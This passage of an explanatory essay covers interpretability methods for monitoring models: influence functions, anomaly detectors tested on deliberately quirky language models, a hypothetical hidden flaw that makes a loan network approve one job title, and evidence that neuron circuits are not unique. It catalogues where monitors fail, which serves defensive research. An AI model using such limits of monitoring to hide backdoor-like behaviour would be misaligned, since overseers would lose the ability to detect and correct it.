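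The paper uses influence functions to check this. They estimate how much a model's behaviour on one example would change if another example had more weight in training. If the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on its parameters in similar ways, the inputs probably engage the same mechanisms.

The method could detect a case that a ranking would miss. Suppose a hidden flaw makes the lender's network approve anyone who enters a particular job title. If only three applicants a month enter that title, the average attributions will barely change, but the network would reach those three approvals through an unusual process.

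However, an anomaly can appear without a rule change. If the trusted set contains only people with credit files, a perfect detector would flag everyone without one, even though the model has always had an income branch. If 20% of the trusted set had no file, the same applicants would look normal. The choice of trusted set affects anomaly detection much as the choice of reference data affects attributions.

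Existing detectors are also unreliable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector on language models with deliberately unusual behaviour. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but needs more work before anyone relies on it when they are high. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more basic difficulty in that current methods can identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are.

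### More than one internal explanation

The same network may have several equally good internal explanations, so even a close look inside it might not settle what its logic is.

To answer one riddle about *The Lion King*, a language model has to work out that the main character is Simba before it can name Scar. When the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires, using three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with what it was when the model was simply asked for the main character, and tested all 4,096 subsets of the group.

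In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to make the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz repeated the test on other two-step questions. Among the questions where the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These counts are based on the model's relative preference between the two answers, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the model write out a reply. Still, they suggest that more than one set of neurons can often be correctly described as having made the decision. Similarly, when two features are interchangeable, either can rank first in equally good models.

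Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can exaggerate a neuron's role. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. But setting them to the values they had on questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Setting them to zero reduced the preference because zero was an abnormal value for them. As with attributions, the result depended on the chosen baseline.

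In small networks trained on toy tasks, researchers can list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) does this and finds several circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on circuits whose title resembles that of the earlier SHAP study, reports that the circuits it obtained by varying the analysis functioned differently.

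A high faithfulness score does not always identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method. In one set of comparisons where the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

These ambiguities matter for monitoring because a team that searches a frozen network for a circuit in January and again in March may find two different ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a safeguard similar to confidence intervals for ranks. Its method repeats the search on versions of the data with random examples deleted, keeps the components that turn up reliably, and leaves the uncertain ones undecided. A simpler check is to repeat the January search several times to see how much the circuit varies, then test the January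 circuit on March's inputs and the March circuit on January's. If each circuit explains the network's behaviour in both months, the difference between them is not evidence that the computation changed.
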